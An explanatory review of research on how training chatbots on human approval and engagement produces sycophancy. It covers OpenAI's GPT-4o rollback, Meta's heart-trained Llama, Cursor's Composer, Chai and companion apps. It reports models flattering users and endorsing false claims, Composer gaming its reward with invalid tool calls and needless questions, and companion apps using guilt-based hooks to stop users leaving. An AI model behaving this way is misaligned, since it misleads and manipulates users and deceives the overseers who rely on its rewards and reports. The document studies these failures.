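A measure of sycophancy that counts all agreement, including agreement with users who are right, will make raters look more biased than they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model first classified each claim the user made as valid, false, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. It then rated the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The study combined these results to identify inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim or failing to raise an important objection.

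The team applied this grader to three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four responses.

The middle columns below give the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often raters chose the response that agreed inappropriately when only one of the two did.

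| Comparisons | Any agreement | Inappropriate agreement | Inappropriate response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points | 50% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Raters in all three datasets also tended to reject responses that wrongly challenged the user, which is a sensible reason to prefer the more agreeable response.

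The results were less reassuring for false claims about morality or other people, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The overall gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to the thumbs-up data that OpenAI used in its 2025 update, because real users cast the votes. Its large gap on false moral claims fits the conjecture that people are most biased when rating answers to their own questions. But its overall gap for inappropriate agreement is no larger than HH-RLHF's, and the datasets differ in topics, models and instructions as well as in who did the rating.

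The grader matched the majority view of three of the study's authors on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a response that the majority considered acceptable, so the absolute rates are probably too high. With two other models as graders, the preferred responses were still more agreeable on average in all three datasets.

### Judging rubrics

Companies can also have a language model rate responses, using written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could reward agreement by accident. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, from a catalogue of 3,602 that chatbots had expressed in real conversations. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony still favoured responses that "avoid contentious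 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages and those trained on the opposites on 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. A copy trained with a neutral rubric did so on 37.89%, only about two points less than the copies trained to emphasise the values.

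The difference grew steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts this kind of growth when the reward stays fixed and optimisation continues. By the end, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. When the team repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the main result doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics have this problem.

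### User profiles

The third part of the Meta study involved no training. Many assistants receive a short profile of the user, or earlier conversations, along with each new message. The researchers gave 14 existing models 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, written to elicit inappropriate agreement. In one, a school student three days from a deadline has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and asks whether this is the right approach.

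Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Long conversations about the person's life raised the rate by about two points, while an equally long exchange about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. The effect therefore seems to come from personal content and not just longer input.

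These invented people stated their preferences more plainly than most users do, and the researchers expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. The researchers didn't change the models' training, so the experiment can't show whether training on human approval taught the models to defer to profiles.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The numbers from Shapira and colleagues are more compatible with those from Bhattacharjee and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. The first group says that optimisation amplifies agreement bias, while the second finds little preference for inappropriate agreement to begin with.

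The Meta study's gaps of about two points are averaged over all pairs, including those in which both responses were equally appropriate or inappropriate, which made up 85% of pairs in HH-RLHF. These ties make the gap look small, but they don't bring the two scores closer, because only mixed pairs determine the difference between them. In mixed pairs, HH-RLHF's raters chose the inappropriate response 58% of the time. If that rate held for every mixed pair and nothing else distinguished the responses, the scores would differ by about 0.32. Agreement that started at 30% would then rise to 45% at β = 2 and 74% at β = 6. With Community Alignment's figures, it would reach only about 32% at β = 6. These calculations are rough, and the true β in a commercial system depends on the scale of its scores and how long training runs. They show that an average gap of two points can matter a good deal, and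 that the choice of raters and prompts can matter more.

A preference for warranted agreement might also lead to unwarranted agreement. In Shapira and colleagues' theory of how raters' bias enters the score, the reward model can learn separate scores for every prompt, so raters who favour agreement with true claims would not affect the scores for false ones. Real reward models, however, have to generalise from limited data. If they can't distinguish true claims from false ones, they may learn that agreement is good in general. Both papers raise this possibility.

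Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited human choices but trained no reward model on them, while Shapira and colleagues measured only reward models. The reward models' scores favoured agreement on 30% to 40% of the prompts, which could reflect this kind of overgeneralisation, but could also come from raters who shared the misconceptions or from the difference in style between the two sets of responses. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a reward model only on comparisons in which the user was right, and then test how it scores agreement with users who are wrong.

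## What thumbs-up and heart reactions did in deployed chatbots

OpenAI and Meta have both described the results of training a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users responded well to the new models in live tests at both companies. But OpenAI began withdrawing its model three days after completing the release, and Meta's most heavily trained version started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations.

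### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it became available in ChatGPT. For each one, staff tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them. The April 2025 update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and, among other things, changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks thumbs data, which can favour agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

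Changes that pass separately can fail together, as in this invented example. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery. Adding a thumbs signal that favours flattery by 0.6 points leaves the correction 0.4 points ahead, and so would any other change that favours flattery by the same amount. Making both changes puts flattery 0.2 points ahead. Suppose also that the starting model corrects and flatters equally often, and that β = 6 in the previous section's notation. The trained model then corrects the user 92% of the time after either change alone, but 23% after both.

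The combined model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts and in an A/B test, where the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said this candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

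Accounts differ on what staff noticed when they tried HH by hand. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account, if complete, would mean that the company mainly lacked a good enough test, while the employees' account would mean that some staff had identified the problem but the company gave more weight to the usage figures. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it says it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

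The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

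That version, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

The problem therefore began before HH, but the thumbs data could still have contributed. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company regularly uses thumbs feedback to shape its models, so earlier versions may have learned from it as well. The statement says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Comparing HH with a copy trained without the added signal would give the clearest evidence, but neither OpenAI's statements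 nor the Times report mentions such a copy.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", a goal that can create its own incentives. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default model. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

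### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user feedback much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score, learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety score. The team repeatedly sampled four responses to a prompt and used the highest-scoring one to update the model, with a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

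| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is much less certain than the larger one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million responses. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while a single user could send many.

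Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between such scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer a typical response from the version trained without hearts to one from the most heart-trained version about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. Part of the loss may come from dividing a fixed amount of training among more goals. Han and colleagues generally found that heart and helpfulness scores rose together, while heart and safety scores moved in opposite directions.

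The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A satisfied user who is about to leave tends to prompt a farewell from the chatbot and then give it a heart. The reward model learned this association and gave the policy higher scores for farewells, whether or not the user was satisfied or leaving. One high-scoring reply to a greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear.

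The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. Even if adding it doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%. Farewells without the word may explain some more of the increase. The most visible change was a more cheerful and emphatic tone, while the length of responses hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

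Many people presumably enjoyed the warmer tone. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, even though people often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react positively to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counter this.

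Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without hearts. When a user said they were unhappy, the original version ended by asking what was on their mind, while a higher-scoring response ended with reassurance and a list of resources. A reward for conversation length would probably have favoured the question. Training on approval and training on engagement can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour in opposite ways, even though people who give more hearts also tend to stay with the product. Testers of HH, by contrast, complained that it tried too hard to keep people talking, and its users both preferred it and returned more often.

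### How people rate flattering advice

Neither company's A/B test measured whether users were better off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined this for advice about personal conflicts, a common use of chatbots. It first tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, which is further evidence that excessive validation predated the April update.

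They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a supportive version of GPT-4o and half got a critical one.

People who talked to the supportive chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. These two effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had read supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with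 75% of those who had read critical ones.

The supportive chatbot would have won an A/B test scored on quality ratings and whether users intended to return, but the test would not have measured the apologies.

Participants mentioned the objectivity or fairness of the supportive chatbot about as often as that of the critical one, although Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them (Stanford, 2026). In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much, so a low rating does not reliably show that advice had little effect.

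A weakness of these experiments is that they compared the supportive chatbot with a critical one. According to the live-chat instructions in an earlier preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the supportive version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version treated them as the opposite. It's not surprising that people prefer the supportive version, and a study without a neutral version cannot show which of the two changed their minds. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts either, so some who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because a crowd had already judged the person who described the dispute to be in the wrong.

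In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to affirming, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming version, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than those who picked another version to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side vote between chatbots may therefore largely record which one made people feel understood.

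Another of their studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, some of whom used no chatbot. The rest each had 12 conversations with one of the three versions. After each session, users of the affirming version reported feeling more understood, more helped and in a better mood than users of the neutral version. Yet over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

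Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether one conversation about a conflict changes how people see the other side. Among 1,099 people, the affirming chatbot did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral one. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise. The two sets of experiments addressed different questions, so they don't show how much.

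### Why A/B tests can miss the harm

Because an A/B test assigns users at random, it can reliably show that a new model caused more thumbs-ups or return visits, but it only shows effects on the outcomes the company measures. Training on user feedback makes this limitation worse, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to win a test scored partly on thumbs-ups, however it earns them. Shapira and colleagues also showed that a preference for flattery in the reward can produce a larger shift in behaviour.

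Across ten earlier models at Meta, a model's average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts it produced in live tests. This strong correlation shows only that the predictor is good at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that on its own, it would mainly reward a positive tone.

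Some harms also affect people who are not in the test at all. Someone who never receives an apology may not use the chatbot.

Severe harm is also too rare for a small test to detect. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. If an update raised such a rate by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%, a company would need roughly 115,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The company would also have to look for this kind of harm, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

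Users liked HH in the A/B test, but there was a backlash when it was released to everyone. Most users may have been content while a vocal minority hated the flattery, and after the release people could compare replies and see that ChatGPT was flattering everyone. The backlash doesn't show that the average user disliked HH, so OpenAI can't count on a similar outcry if a future model flatters people more subtly.

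xAI ran a similar test on Grok 4.1 in November 2025 but did not withdraw the model in the same way. In blind comparisons on live traffic, xAI found that users preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time. Gizmodo, citing xAI's model card, reported that the sycophancy score had risen from 0.07 to 0.19 in the version that reasons before answering and to 0.23 in the version that doesn't. Users may have preferred the new model because of other changes, and the figures don't show that xAI trained on their votes, but the votes alone would not have revealed the rise in sycophancy.

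Adding an automated judge does not guarantee an independent check either. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to undermine the user's own judgement.

### Retraining every few hours

In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described a much faster version of this kind of training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, a model that writes and edits software. It then turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent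 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. It must issue a correctly formatted instruction, called a tool call, to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

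Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. The original reward had produced too many questions, unlike Meta's hearts, which had halved the number of follow-up questions.

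Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people trying to finish a job notice when the model fails. This is plausible for software, since bad code often breaks and users delete it, so whether an edit survives partly measures whether it worked. Even so, it was the company's monitoring that exposed the unnecessary questions. The argument seems less plausible for personal advice, because someone who gets flattering advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad.

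Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Cursor has since become part of Musk's SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was trained alongside it. Frequent retraining lets a company correct a faulty reward quickly but leaves less time to notice one. OpenAI needed about two days of full public use to conclude that HH had gone wrong. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out nine versions in that time.

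## Training for conversation length and return visits

Users reacted with a heart to only about one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's messages. But after every message the user either replies or leaves, so a company that trains on engagement has a label for nearly every response it has sent.

### Turning conversations into labels

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers explained how they used such labels in Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They chose a cut-off K and labelled each past response

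y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and y = 0 otherwise

If a user leaves after the tenth response, K = 1 labels the first nine responses 1 and the tenth 0. K = 2 labels the first eight 1 and the last two 0, on the theory that both of those responses contributed to the user leaving.

A reward model then learns to predict the probability that y = 1 from the recent conversation and a proposed response. Chai used this probability as a score for best-of-N selection, generating four drafts for each message and sending the one with the highest score. A company can also use the scores to pick training examples or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

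The label counts every user departure as a failure by the chatbot. For example, if someone gets the answer they wanted, writes "thanks, that's everything" and closes the app, the chatbot's reply to the thanks gets a zero.

The choice of label can change how the chatbot behaves. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several labels using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot. They trained a separate classifier on each label, had the chatbot draft 20 responses, and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the selected responses with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour.

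| Response chosen | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17% | 9% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3 points | 16% | 7% |
| Likeliest to get any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Likeliest to get a reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| Likeliest to get a joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

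Choosing responses that were likely to get any reply made the chatbot more provocative, and people did not like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may goad users into replying once more. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 responses per row. If so, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could still be due to chance, but the fall to 8.5% under the joy label is less likely to be.

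### Why retention is harder to learn from

Retention is the share of users who come back. Chai mainly uses day-30 retention, the share of new users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Irvine and colleagues say that companies often want to optimise retention, but that it is expensive to measure because the same chatbot has to serve the same group of users for the whole month.

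A return visit is also weak evidence about the quality of any one response. Someone who receives 300 responses in a month supplies 300 labels for whether they replied, but only one for whether they came back on day 30, and that one label can't be traced to particular responses. They may have come back because of a notification, a new feature or loneliness. Conversation length also depends on more than the wording of responses. When Chai added a one-second delay to its responses, conversations became 3% shorter.

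Retention is also noisier than conversation length. Chai's tests of conversation length usually ran for about twelve hours and had error margins of roughly 1.3 percentage points, while its retention test had margins of about 4.5 points even after thirty days.

Improvements in overall metrics can also hide losses among some users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a test on Pinterest's home feed in which a new negative reward applied one time threshold to all users. Overall metrics for the feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among users outside the core group. The single threshold did not fit these users' habits.

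One way around the delay is to predict an earlier return visit. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that a Meta team trained to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. The team wanted to forecast which versions of an assistant would do well in seven-day A/B tests, so that it could choose among training checkpoints and system prompts before using scarce test traffic.

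The classifier was unreliable on its own. In eight later experiments with 113 comparisons, it predicted a clear rise or fall in engagement 72 times. It was right 24 times and had the direction backwards 31 times, all in comparisons between models of different capability tiers. A formula that combined the classifier's score with three other facts, including capability tier, made 75 predictions, of which 58 were right and none had the direction backwards.

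Li and colleagues do not establish why the raw score pointed the wrong way. A good answer may fully resolve the user's question, so they have no reason to return that afternoon but are more likely to use the assistant later in the week. Whatever the reason, a model that accurately recognises what came before a quick return can still be bad at recognising what brings people back.

### Chai's results

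Chai tested its system on groups of 10,000 new daily users. The reward model lengthened conversations with a 6-billion-parameter chatbot by up to 70% and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. Each tenfold increase in user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

The most informative experiment compared three labels over thirty days: whether the conversation continued, whether the user accepted the response instead of regenerating it, and whether both happened.

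| Reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding responses that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as aiming for longer conversations did. The error ranges for the two retention figures (±4.4 and ±4.5 points) don't overlap. A company that used conversation length as a proxy for retention would therefore have chosen the label that improved retention less.

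This is modest evidence for retention as a goal, since pressing "regenerate" is a fairly direct complaint about quality. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return more often because they find the chatbot captivating. They also recorded how often users regenerated responses and their star ratings, but not whether users benefited from talking to the chatbot.

### CharacterFlywheel

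In March 2026, Meta published a much fuller account of engagement training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight after. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

Meta followed the same process for each version. It deployed a model and sampled its conversations, capping any one character at 3% of the sample so that the most popular ones didn't dominate. Annotators compared pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and Meta trained Bradley-Terry reward models on their choices. It then generated several new responses to users' messages and kept the best-scoring ones as training examples. Meta trained the new model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning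 against the reward model. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each side.

Meta therefore used users' behaviour mainly at the end, when the A/B test showed whether a version had worked. It did train classifiers to predict users' reactions, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used them only to help choose training examples because it judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Thumbs-ups clustered around farewells, much as hearts had in Meta's other chatbot. Rates of positive reactions also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the response.

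Meta reports two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly users engaged during the test week, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total engagement per user among those who engaged at all. Depth can rise because light users stop coming, so it is of little use without breadth.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the gain came from pictures. Letting users ask for them added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. Version 10, which could also send pictures unprompted and included other changes, added another 2.1%. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest model produced 10.6% more depth than reinforcement learning on conversations with earlier models.

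The characters also got better at some things users presumably want. The rate at which they broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%.

Meta applied the safety standards of Llama 3.1, the model it started from. Automatic classifiers checked new characters, a sample of conversations, and live messages, and blocked those that failed. People reviewed uncertain or reported characters, and each new model had to pass automated tests and an adversarial review before release. A separate filter removed identifying information from the data. The safety checks target harmful content. Nie and colleagues also list quality measures, which cover such things as length, emojis, refusals and a preachy tone, but they report no results on loneliness, dependence or how users felt after weeks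 of use.

### Version 12

In 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's, compared with 50% to 65% for versions that succeeded. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Despite version 12's high scores on users' conversations, breadth was flat (+0.05%) in the A/B test and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped, which made the characters sound formulaic. Meta then decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again, but three versions are only weak evidence that the threshold works.

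The rule guards against reward model errors that lower engagement, but not against cases where engagement is a poor measure of what is good for users. If version 12 had made people talk more and feel worse, it would have counted as a success. The researchers' claim that the process corrects itself within a few versions has the same limit, because the process can correct only problems that someone measures.

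### Companion apps and goodbyes

A reward for longer conversations conflicts most plainly with a user's wishes when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character, and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint at something the user would miss.

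| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can work without such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 adults talk with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a friendly farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Anger explained part of the response to more aggressive replies. In a sample of the conversations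 that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

Chai's reply label would reward the hook. With K = 1, a friendly farewell nearly always gets a zero because the user leaves, while the hook often gets a one. A longer-term measure might not correct this. In another experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The rating was 74 for a character that "grabbed" the user's arm and 43 for the hook, about the same as the 46 for a neutral farewell. These ratings are weak evidence about real retention because they measure intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that crude tactics drive users away and that the subtler hook doesn't.

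None of this shows that engagement training taught the apps to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the replies come from training, developers' prompts or something else. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked from the screen, and a character written as a jealous lover will object when someone leaves. Chai, the one company in the audit whose engagement training is described here, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five. But its models may have changed a great deal since 2023, so the low rate doesn't rule out an effect of engagement training. A direct test would compare goodbyes from two copies of a model, only one trained on replies.

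### What randomised trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

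People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Many accounts of the study lead with this result, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not assign participants to heavy or light use, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. The preregistered questions, set out in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about the effects of voice and conversation topic. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the study's minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

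The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People with the engaging voice used the chatbot most, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at equal levels of use, they were less dependent and less lonely than people who typed, so the version that attracted more use did not appear more harmful. This result needs caution because the voice affected how long people talked, and comparing only people with similar usage therefore partly undoes the random assignment.

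A larger British study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous, self-disclosing and apparently invested in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

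At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But the gap in attachment widened over the month. Users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. They also became more interested in having AI companions in future. But they did not rate the chatbot as more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the colder versions.

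Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern also seen in addiction. Wanting, measured as sadness at the end of conversations, rose while liking fell for 23% of participants. Both rose for 45%. Some of the 23% is probably noise, since two uncertain trends will sometimes point in opposite directions by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, about one more showed it for every 11.

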